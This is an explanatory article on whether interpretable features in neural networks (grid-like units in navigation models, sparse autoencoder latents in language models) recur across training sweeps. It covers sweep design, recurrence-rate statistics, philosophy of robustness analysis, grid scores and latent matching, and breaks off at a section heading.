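# Testing whether interpretable features in neural networks survive changes in training: sweeps in neuroscience models and sparse autoencoders

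## What a feature is, and what it means for one to be robust

An interpretable feature is a pattern inside a trained neural network that a person can recognise and name, such as an artificial neuron that responds to curved edges or a combination of neurons that becomes active on legal text. Researchers usually find such a pattern in a single network, trained once. Training again with a different architecture, or even just different random starting values, might produce a network without it. To learn how often that happens, researchers train many networks (or many copies of the tool used to find features in a network) under different conditions and count the cases in which the feature reappears.

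A feature found in one trained network could be there for several reasons. It may follow from the task, so that almost any network that learns the task will have it. It may be peculiar to that network. Or it may be an artefact of a setting that the experimenter chose before training and could reasonably have chosen differently. Researchers often assume the first explanation. When a network trained on some problem develops units that resemble brain cells, neuroscientists may infer that the brain is solving the same problem. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this inference in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. In AI safety, some researchers hope to list every feature in a language model so that they can check, for example, that it will never lie, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Features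 that came from the experimenter's settings would undermine both projects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two fields face the same problem of inference, and they recommend testing what stays the same across random seeds and implementations.

### Units, activations and directions

A neural network consists of units (artificial neurons), usually in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A unit's tuning is how its activation depends on something the researcher can measure, such as an animal's position in a room or the language of a text.

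A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in this activation space is a mixture of units in fixed proportions. A single unit is the special case of a direction along one axis.

Researchers turned to directions because single units often looked like a muddle. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model at Anthropic and described a unit that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a unit is polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Bricken and colleagues therefore wrote each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

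x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction of length one, and each f measures how strongly its feature is present on the input. There can be more directions than units, but on any one input most of the f's are zero.

Researchers are again disputing whether units are so muddled. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is a unit's positive or its negative activations taken separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a unit adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. They found a unit contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each case is a single occasion, so a unit could still respond to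 unrelated inputs at different times. The answer determines whether someone who retrains a network should look for a matching unit or a matching direction in the new one.

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in different senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a neuron, a linear direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a group of parts that jointly carry out some computation). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points to a deeper ambiguity, between a part of the network and a property of the input, such as the presence of the Golden Gate Bridge. If two networks respond to pictures of the bridge through quite different internal parts, the feature has recurred in the second sense but not in the first. In most tests of robustness, the feature is an internal pattern, either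 the tuning of a unit or a direction in activation space.

### Training choices, seeds and sweeps

Before training starts, researchers make several training choices, which are the architecture, the loss, the outputs the network should learn to produce, the data, and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Training also needs a seed, a number from which the computer generates everything random in the training, including the initial weights. There is no scientific reason to prefer one seed to another, so a feature that appears under one seed but not another is hard to attribute to the task.

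A run is one training of one network, and a sweep is a set of runs in which the researcher systematically varies the choices. A feature's recurrence rate is the share of comparable runs in which it appears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to single features in the dictionaries discussed below by estimating the probability that a similar feature reappears in an independent training run. Robustness in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on what the sweep varied. For example, a feature that appears across a hundred seeds may disappear when the loss changes.

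Much early interpretability research relied on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, which helped persuade many researchers that networks in general pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata changed the architecture while keeping the model's size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last-layer units became easily interpretable. This suggests that the difficulty was largely due to InceptionV1's design rather than a general property of neural networks.

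### Grid cells, place cells and path integration

Sweeps have been used most fully in work on two kinds of brain cell, place cells and grid cells. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is at one or several particular spots. The neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many spots, regardless of the animal's speed and direction. These spots form a regular triangular lattice across the floor, called "hexagonal" because each spot has six nearest neighbours at equal distances. Grid cells are grouped into modules. All cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next. Many researchers connect grid cells with path integration, the ability to estimate one's position by adding up one's own movements.

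To model this, researchers train networks on simulated walks through a square arena, 2.2 metres on a side in the set-up that Schaeffer and colleagues follow. The network receives a starting position and a stream of velocities, and must output its current position in some encoding, called the readout target. After training, the researchers run the network on long walks and average each unit's activation within each small patch of floor. The resulting firing map shows the unit's tuning, and a grid score measures how closely the map matches a hexagonal lattice. Several groups saw hexagonal maps and concluded that learning to path-integrate produces grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 such networks and found that most learned to path-integrate but few developed grid-like units.

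### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

In a navigation network the researcher can read the feature straight off a unit. In language models, much of the work on features puts a second trained network in between: the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In the notation of Paulo and Belrose, with z added for the values in the middle, it computes

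z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E and adds constants e, which gives one number for each entry in the set. The sparsity rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds the results to a constant vector d, which gives x̂, an approximation of x. The directions are the columns of D and make up the SAE's dictionary. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, along with the encoder weights that activate it. Dictionaries often have many more entries than the layer has units. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 units, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

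Training needs no labels. In the older design, the ReLU SAE, it lowers the loss

||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

averaged over a great many activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the latents' values, and λ sets its weight. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but a small change in z almost never alters that number, so training would get no hint of which way to move, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain. They also describe a loophole: an SAE could escape the penalty by making every value in z tiny and every direction in D correspondingly long. To close it, researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one.

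A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a layer of three units and an SAE with five latents. On some input the activation vector is x = (1.8, 3.1, 0.9), and the encoder gives the latents the values 3.0, 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.1. Suppose the sparsity rule keeps only the two largest. If the first latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the second has (0, 0.6, 0.8), and d is zero, then

x̂ = 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.0, 0.8)

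The reconstruction is off by 0.1 on two of the units, a squared error of 0.02. If the first latent tends to respond to academic citations and the second to Korean text, we can read the three numbers as "strongly a citation, somewhat Korean." The middle unit would seem polysemantic if we looked at it alone, because it has a nonzero weight in both directions.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, here with k = 2. A ReLU SAE zeroes only the negative values, so on the same input the third latent would stay on at 0.2. If that latent's direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and λ is 0.1, keeping it on raises the squared error from 0.02 to 0.036 and the penalty from 0.40 to 0.42, so training would adjust the encoder slightly towards switching it off on similar inputs. A ReLU SAE becomes sparse through many such small adjustments, and the number of active latents can differ from input to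 input.

The L1 penalty also makes the values of latents that should be active too small, a side effect called shrinkage. If only one latent is active and its accurate value is 3.0, the loss (3.0 − z)² + 0.1z is lowest at z = 2.95. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty, since the TopK rule already guarantees sparsity. Their basic training loss is just the squared error, and the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. They found that TopK SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. But every input gets k latents, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues think is probably suboptimal.

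### Choices in the network and choices in the SAE

An SAE has its own seed, width (the number of latents), sparsity rule, training data and training length. The features it finds in a language model therefore depend on both the model's training and the SAE's.

Neuroscience sweeps vary how the network is trained. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the architecture, the optimiser, the readout target, the loss and the seed, among other things, and inspected the units directly. Most tests of SAEs leave the language model unchanged. In their main experiments, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the outputs of one layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. In the largest model they tried, Llama 3 8B, SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

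Those SAEs were all trained on the same language model, so differences between them cannot come from the model. The differences mean that the activations and the loss allow more than one decomposition, and a direction that one SAE misses may still matter to the model. Close agreement would show only that SAEs find consistent features in this particular model. A second model, trained from another seed, might contain different features, and training more SAEs on the first model could not reveal that. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, but counted the similar features they found in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any single model.

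Whether a feature recurs also depends on the level at which networks are compared. Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, where separately trained networks arrive at the same internal representations, from weak universality, where they arrive at the same algorithms or computational patterns but may encode them differently. They find more support for weak universality. So a unit found in only one network may be that network's way of performing a computation that all the others also perform.

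### Other meanings of robustness

In machine learning, "robust" more often describes resistance to disturbed inputs. To test that property, researchers keep the trained network fixed, alter the input (by adding noise to an image or rewording a prompt, for example) and check whether the feature still responds as before. A sweep instead alters the training and keeps the test inputs fixed. Barez and colleagues discuss the two separately in their survey, listing instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs and adversarial robustness among the field's open problems. A feature can have either property without the other. A unit with a hexagonal firing map might keep it when the velocity signal is noisy and still be the only such unit in a hundred runs. A latent for French text might appear in every SAE but stop activating when a few words are misspelled.

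Recurrence also does not prove that a network uses the feature. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that a researcher can decode from a network's activations and information that the network's later computations use. To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the feature and checking whether the output changes. A pattern in the data could leave a trace in every run without affecting what any of the networks do. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for, so such a trace would not count as a feature under their definition.

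## Designing a sweep and reading its results

### Choosing the settings

To design a sweep, a researcher lists the training choices that might by themselves produce the feature, gives each a range of values, and decides which combinations to train. The list has to include details missing from published papers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code behind a series of grid-cell papers used a different readout target from the one described in the text, and that the grid-like units depended on this difference.

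A full grid covers every combination of values, so each network has neighbours that differ from it in only one choice. This makes comparison easy, but the grid grows quickly. Six choices with five values each make 15,625 settings, or 46,875 runs with three seeds per setting. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next sensory observation instead of a position. They kept their grid to 1,000 settings by varying only three quantities, at ten values each: the noise in the network, the rate at which activity decays, and the share of the input hidden from the network.

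With random sampling, the researcher draws a new value for every choice in each setting and stops when the budget runs out. In a thousand draws, the researcher would try about a thousand different noise levels, compared with ten in the grid. This helps when only a few choices matter and nobody knows which, but it leaves hardly any two networks that differ in just one choice.

The smallest design starts from a baseline and changes one choice at a time, which takes 25 settings for the six choices above. Wang and colleagues used this design to test which components their model needed. When they dropped the rule that each neuron must either excite or inhibit all its targets, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3.

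### Seeds, failed runs and the count

Each setting should have several seeds, because a single run cannot separate the effect of the setting from luck. In one part of their sweep, Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with a family of readout targets that were promising in theory. One network scored higher than those trained with the readout already known to produce grids, but two runs that differed from it only in seed scored poorly. If the researchers had used one seed per setting, they might have reported a second way to produce grid cells.

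Wang and colleagues trained one network per setting in their grid, each with a different seed. They can compare noise levels, since 100 networks share each level, but they cannot tell whether an odd result at a single setting would recur with another seed. They also trained ten networks that differed only in their seeds, and these had 30.0 ± 19.2 grid-like units (mean and standard deviation) and 299.4 ± 4.9 place-like units. Both grid-like counts in the before-and-after comparison, 58 and 3, lie within one and a half standard deviations of the mean. One pair of networks is therefore weak evidence that the rule matters, although the firing maps also changed from lattices to irregular stripes and patches.

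Runs that fail the task should not count towards the recurrence rate, because a network that never learned to navigate provides no evidence about what learning to navigate produces. Schaeffer and colleagues required a position error below 10 cm. If 600 of 1,000 networks pass such a test and 30 of those have the feature, the recurrence rate is 5%, not 3%. The researcher should still report the number of failures for each setting, because excluding them changes the mix of settings that remain. For SAEs, the corresponding test might be a minimum reconstruction accuracy at a given sparsity.

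The count also needs a rule for deciding whether a network has the feature. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network if even one unit passed the threshold, which makes their rates upper bounds. Wang and colleagues found 58 grid-like units at a grid-score threshold of 0.3 and 542 at 0.1. A threshold is hard to interpret without a null baseline, the score expected by chance.

### Why the rate depends on the region

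A recurrence rate is an average over the settings in the sweep, so it depends on the mix of settings, including the scale on which the researcher samples a range. Suppose a sweep covers learning rates (the size of each training step) from 0.0001 to 0.1, and a feature appears in every run with a learning rate below 0.01 and in no others. The recurrence rate is about 10% if the researcher samples the range evenly, but about 67% if the researcher samples it evenly on a logarithmic scale, as is common for learning rates.

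Sampling more heavily near known successes raises the measured rate. If a feature appears in 80% of runs in a region that holds 5% of the settings, and in 1% of runs elsewhere, an even sample gives a rate of about 5%, while a sample with half its runs in that region gives about 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues could not cover the whole space, so they deliberately concentrated on conditions close to those that had produced grid cells before. This favoured the claim they were criticising, which strengthens their finding that few networks develop grid-like units. In a study reporting a high rate, the same sampling would be a serious flaw. Researchers can correct for it by reporting the rates for the two regions separately, or by weighting the runs so that each region counts in proportion to its size.

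### Attributing variation to choices, interactions and seeds

Suppose a sweep crosses two losses with two architectures, using many seeds for each combination, and the feature appears in these shares of runs:

| | Architecture 1 | Architecture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 90% | 10% |
| Loss B | 10% | 10% |

The feature appears in 30% of runs overall. If we score each run 1 when the feature appears and 0 when it does not, the variance of the scores is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Within each cell of the table the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which only seeds can explain. The remaining 0.12 comes from differences between settings. Loss A averages 50% and loss B 10%, which contributes 0.04. Architecture contributes another 0.04 in the same way. The last 0.04 is the interaction, the extra effect of combining loss A with architecture 1. So seeds account for 43% of the variance, and the loss, the architecture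 and their interaction account for 19% each.

Changing one choice at a time would be misleading here. Starting from loss A with architecture 1, changing either the loss or the architecture destroys the feature in most runs. Starting from loss B with architecture 2, neither change makes any difference, so a researcher might conclude that both choices are irrelevant. A grid covering every combination reveals the interaction, but each combination needs more than one seed to separate the interaction from seed noise.

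These percentages also depend on the ranges tested, so a claim like "architecture explains most of the variation" describes a particular sweep. If the researcher had trained only with loss A, architecture would account for 64% of the variance instead of 19%.

### How precise a rate is

Small sweeps leave a lot of room for error, especially when the feature never appears. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

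p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good once n reaches a few dozen. If a feature is absent from three runs out of three, its true rate could still be as high as 63%. The limit falls to 26% after ten such runs, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand. Likewise, a feature that appears in ten runs out of ten could have a true rate as low as 74%.

For counts in between, one can use the exact binomial interval, which includes every success rate under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. One success in 1,086 runs gives a 95% interval from about 0.002% to 0.5%. One success in the three sibling runs alone gives an interval from about 1% to 91%, so we learn very little from these seeds about how often that setting works.

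These formulas assume independent runs. Runs that share a setting tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information about the region. If each setting has m seeds and a share ρ of the variance lies between settings, the effective number of runs is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.5, 300 runs at 100 randomly chosen settings, with three seeds each, are worth about 150 independent runs. For a fixed number of runs, using more settings and fewer seeds per setting improves the estimate for the region but makes the estimate for each setting less precise.

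### When recurrence is evidence

Even a precise rate may not distinguish between two explanations. Suppose a feature appears in a sweep where every run used the same readout target. If the task requires the feature, we might expect to see it in a given run with probability 0.9, since training and detection sometimes fail. If the readout target produces the feature instead, the probability is also 0.9, because every run had that target. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1, so the observation does not favour either explanation. A hundred more runs with the same target would not help, because each would also have a ratio of 1.

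Now the researcher changes the target and checks that the new network still learns the task. If the task requires the feature, the probability of seeing it is still 0.9. If the old target produced it, the probability is perhaps 0.1. If the feature appears, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the task explanation, which would move someone who started at even odds to 90% confidence in it. If the feature is absent, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the old target.

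The 0.1 is a judgement about how different the new target is from the old one. If the two are so similar that the feature would appear 60% of the time anyway, the ratio is only 1.5. Extra seeds with the new target add less evidence than they seem to, because if that target also produces the feature, it will do so under most seeds. The result also doesn't help rule out explanations based on other choices that stayed fixed, such as the activation function, because the feature has the same 0.9 probability of appearing under those explanations.

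### Robustness analysis in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have argued about this inference for decades, mostly in connection with mathematical models. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) asked how a biologist can tell whether a result comes from the essentials of a model or from its simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, he called the result a "robust theorem". For example, he used three quite different models to derive the result that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broader range of conditions.

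Levins's example of a fragile result is closer to the problem with sweeps. Two models implied that a species that multiplies faster will have a smaller average population. Levins traced their agreement to an artefact they shared, which was that a high growth rate in the equations also made an oversized population crash faster. Nobody had intended this when defining the growth rate, and adding a simple term for predation could reverse the result.

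Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, turned the idea into a general procedure: examine a variety of independent ways of reaching a result, look for what stays the same, find the conditions on which that depends, and explain the failures. If three independent derivations each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. This calculation requires the derivations to be independent, and Wimsatt described a case where they were not. Twelve mathematical models had suggested that natural selection between groups of organisms is rarely important, but experiments with flour beetles found a strong effect. The biologist Michael Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which biased the results against group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five.

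Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to robustness analysis as a whole. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* explains their objection that Levins's method requires the models to share an assumption, so the models cannot be independent. Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) reports two more objections. If at least one model in the set is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false in some respect, or do not know whether any is true, and then agreement among the models does not guarantee that the result is true. Orzack and Sober also complained that robustness analysis would confirm claims about nature without any data.

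Levins replied in 1993 that observation does play a part, first when the biologist chooses the shared core and later when someone tests its predictions. Weisberg's reply gives up part of the original claim and holds that robustness analysis discovers a conditional statement: other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result follows. The standard example is a model of predators and prey. In its simplest version, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, and b the rate at which predators turn prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the prey gain relative to the predators. If the modeller adds a limit on the number of prey, the model's endless oscillations disappear but the effect of the pesticide remains. Whether a real lake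 or forest has the common structure is a separate, empirical question. When this view is applied to networks, a shared training choice becomes a stated condition of the conclusion instead of a hidden weakness: networks trained with this readout target develop the feature.

Schupbach rejects independence as the standard. Instead, a new test adds support when the favoured explanation predicts the result and a surviving rival predicts its absence, which is the case of 0.9 against 0.1. For example, Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, and then saw powdered minerals do the same. The two experiments shared almost everything, so errors in one would probably have affected the other, but the second was still valuable because it ruled out the idea that the motion came from something alive in the pollen. Schupbach also mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that biologists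 saw in early electron micrographs of bacteria. It appeared only with certain methods of preparing the sample, and turned out to be an artefact.

Two recent papers bear on how far this applies to trained networks. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but doubts that it covers most agreement between models. If several epidemic models predict that an intervention will work, its success in the real world can explain their predictions only if the models track the world, and not by luck. Harris compares one kind of agreement to a room of people who have all promised to name the same murder suspect, whether or not they saw the crime, so that questioning a second person adds nothing. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, argues that learning that a result survives without a suspect assumption justifies a modest gain in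 a modeller's confidence, but a negligible one if everyone already expected the assumption to be irrelevant. Lehtinen also distinguishes models from experiments, where the repeated result is itself empirical evidence.

A sweep can be an experiment on its subject or a study of models of that subject, depending on the claim. If the claim is that learning to path-integrate produces grid-like units in artificial networks, each run is an experiment on such a network. The objection about confirmation without data then doesn't apply, though the problem of shared choices remains. If the claim is about the brain, the networks are models of it, and even perfect agreement among them doesn't close Harris's gap. An SAE is more like a microscope, and its training choices are like the preparation of the sample.

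### The same idea in statistics

Statisticians face a similar problem when analyzing data. To test one hypothesis, a researcher has to decide which outliers to drop, which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit, and different decisions can give different answers. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes a multiverse analysis as one in which the researcher runs a set of defensible combinations of these decisions and checks whether the effect survives. A specification curve plots the estimates in order of size, with marks underneath showing which decisions produced each one.

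Very few of the analyses in a sweep can agree with the original study. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers 3,072 ways of analysing the question behind one published study, which had four outcomes. Only six analyses (0.2%) reproduced the original findings on all four outcomes. About a third failed to confirm at least one finding, another third reversed at least one, and in the remaining third at least one statistical model could not be fitted to the data. The paper reports these fitting failures as a separate category, so a reader can see how much they matter.

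A multiverse can also be too large. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recounts a dispute over an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations of decisions. A critic argued that the analysis exaggerated uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior. The choice of sampled region is again the source of bias, but in the opposite direction, because settings that no competent researcher would use can make a sound result look fragile.

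Analyses sometimes disagree because different causal assumptions can call for different control variables. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) therefore divides the variation in results into variation between causal models and variation within each one. In one simulation, the median share between causal models was 99.6%, so the smaller decisions within each model had almost no effect. A sweep of networks can have the same structure if changing the readout target changes the problem the network has to solve.

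In machine learning, a multiverse analysis might test whether one optimiser generalises better than another, with each universe being a new training run with a different learning rate, batch size or dataset. A sweep for an interpretable feature is a multiverse of this type. Every universe has seed noise, unlike in most reanalyses of a fixed dataset, so using a single run per setting is riskier.

### Features confined to a narrow region

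A low recurrence rate counts against the claim that the task alone produces a feature. It is much weaker evidence about whether any particular system has the feature, because a brain or a commercial language model is not a random draw from the sweep. Suppose a feature appears in 95% of runs in a region that covers 2% of the settings, and never elsewhere. Its overall rate is 1.9%, but we should expect to find it in a system that lies in that region.

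It is hard to show that the system lies in that region. For the brain, using its grid cells as evidence would be circular if the aim is to explain them. Schaeffer and colleagues think that energy use, the number of neurons and the later uses of the signal help determine which solution the brain adopts, so measuring these could narrow down the region. Their own evidence counts against the settings that worked in their sweep, because those settings used readout targets that do not look like real place cells. *Inference to the More Robust Explanation* argues that, among competing models in biology, one that gives the result over a wider range of parameter values, and so needs less tuning, is more plausible for that reason.

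A language model's developers know its architecture, data and loss, so they can place it directly in the sweep. A feature that depends on that exact combination is still a feature of the model. Even if InceptionV1's design causes its hard-to-interpret units, anyone studying that network still has to deal with them.

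## Recognising the same feature in different runs

A recurrence rate depends on a rule for deciding when two runs contain the same feature. Some features have a description that applies to any network, such as a hexagonal firing map, so a researcher can score each run against that description. Most SAE latents have no such description, so the researcher has to compare the latents of one SAE with those of another.

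### Firing maps and the grid score

A network unit's firing map shows its average activation in each small square of floor. For a live animal, researchers divide the number of spikes (the neuron's electrical pulses) in each square by the time the animal spent there, usually after smoothing both. The squares in *The Preferred Directions of Conjunctive Grid X Head Direction Cells* are 3 cm wide. The network maps in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* have 64 × 64 squares and come from 5,000 walks of 20 steps, which gives about 24 visits per square.

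The researcher then shifts a copy of the map and correlates it with the original where the two overlap. Plotting the correlation for many different shifts gives the autocorrelogram. It always has a peak at the centre, where the shift is zero. A hexagonal lattice also lines up with itself when shifted by one step in any of six directions, so six more peaks form a ring around the centre. The ring looks the same wherever in the room the firing spots lie, so it is easier to score than the map itself.

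To compute the grid score, the researcher cuts out the ring, leaving out the central peak (which would match itself at any rotation), and correlates it with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal ring matches after a turn of 60° or 120° but not after 30°, 90° or 150°. If r is the correlation at each angle, the usual score is

grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

For a fairly clean hexagonal lattice, the correlations might be 0.72 and 0.71 at 60° and 120°, and −0.35, −0.42 and −0.34 at the other three angles. The score is then 0.71 − (−0.34) = 1.05. A square lattice matches itself when rotated by 90°, which makes the subtracted term large and the score negative.

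The score is also calculated in other ways. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* uses only the difference between 60° and 90°. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* takes the highest score over a series of rings of different sizes, which will also raise the scores of maps without a lattice. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* replaces the difference with a ratio of averages. A threshold chosen for one version therefore can't simply be used for another. Thresholds also vary between network studies. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) uses 0.37 and Schaeffer and colleagues use 0.8, so a unit scoring 0.5 would count in the first study but not the second.

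Schaeffer and colleagues found high-scoring units whose maps had triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern, so a high score does not guarantee a lattice. To see why, suppose a unit fires at only three spots, the corners of an equilateral triangle. Six shifts of the map move one corner onto another, and these shifts form a regular hexagon when plotted as points. The autocorrelogram therefore has the same ring of six peaks as a true grid cell's.

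### Lenient rules, noise and positive controls

In Schaeffer and colleagues' sweep, a network counts if a single unit passes, so false positives add up quickly. If a unit without a lattice has a 0.1% chance of passing, and units pass independently, a network of 1,000 such units has a 63% chance of containing at least one that passes. Their rates are therefore upper bounds, provided that real grid-like units reliably score above 0.8. A low share of passing networks is good evidence that the feature is rare, but a high share would be weak evidence that it is common until someone had inspected the units' maps.

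A researcher can find out what scores arise by chance by making maps from noise. Each map's squares are filled with random numbers and blurred with a low-pass filter, and then every value below a threshold is set to zero. Blurring turns the noise into bumps of similar width, and thresholding imitates units that cannot have negative activations. A small arena has room for only a few bumps, and sometimes they form a rough hexagon. The blur should match the smoothness of the units' own maps, or the test will be too easy to pass.

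Comparison with noise has changed how researchers interpret a prominent 2018 result, in which Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal units in a network trained to navigate. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that the patterns were indistinguishable from low-pass-filtered noise. Schaeffer and colleagues used noise that was both filtered and thresholded, and found that most types of network they trained to output bump-shaped encodings of position did no better than this noise.

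Neuroscientists working with animals usually shuffle the recording instead. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* shifted each cell's activity along the animal's path by a random interval of at least 30 seconds, recomputed the grid score, and did this 1,000 times per cell. Shuffling preserves the cell's pattern of firing over time but breaks its link with position. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* requires a cell to beat the 95th percentile of its own shuffled scores, so about 5% of cells with no link to position would still pass. A shuffle is also a weak test for a unit with a smooth but irregular map, because the unit does respond to position and its map may happen to score better than the shuffled ones. Filtered noise is a better comparison in that case.

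Low scores also need checking, since they could come from a mistake in the code, maps that are too coarse or a ring of the wrong size. As a positive control, Schaeffer and colleagues used networks trained with the difference of softmaxes, the one readout already known to produce grids. These networks scored highly under the same procedure, so it can detect grid-like units when they are present.

### Matching latents by direction

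The latents of an SAE have no natural order. If we swap the first and third latents in the toy SAE above, moving their encoder weights along with their directions, every reconstruction stays the same. Paulo and Belrose point out that two SAEs can therefore have identical features but very different-looking weights. The length of a latent's direction is also arbitrary unless the researcher fixes it.

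Cosine similarity ignores length. For two vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The simplest way to use it is maximum-cosine matching: for each latent in the first SAE, take the highest cosine with any latent in the second. Several latents can end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching instead gives each latent a partner of its own and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine, which a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm can find without trying every pairing.

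Suppose that two SAEs have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Maximum-cosine matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so the average similarity is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83. One-to-one matching allows only one of them to be paired with B1. The best pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with an average of (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.65. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would lower the average to 0.60.

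The maximum-cosine score also depends on which SAE you start from. Starting from the B latents, the best cosines are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.75, which average 0.65. The 0.30 is for B2, which nothing in the first SAE resembles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore averages the scores from both starting points, which would give 0.74 here.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, recommend the one-to-one score as a standard measure. Their mean correlation coefficient (MCC) for two dictionaries A and B is

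MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_M Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where M is a one-to-one pairing, the sum runs over the pairs in M, and n is the size of the smaller dictionary. In the example it is 0.65. The cost grows with the cube of n, so doubling the dictionary makes the calculation about eight times longer. With 65,536 latents, it took Song and colleagues a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

Because the formula takes the absolute value, opposite directions count as a perfect match. That makes sense for methods in which a feature's value can be positive or negative. In most SAEs the values cannot be negative, so a latent that pushes activations one way cannot replace one that pushes them the opposite way. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign.

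The choice between the two kinds of matching has mattered less in practice than in the example. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of common features with both methods. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that each method counted as matched, and the overlap (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.978. Maximum-cosine matching also takes much less computation. It is reasonable for checking whether a particular latent has a counterpart, but it can hide cases where one SAE has several near-copies of a latent that the other has only once.

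### Thresholds and the reappearance probability

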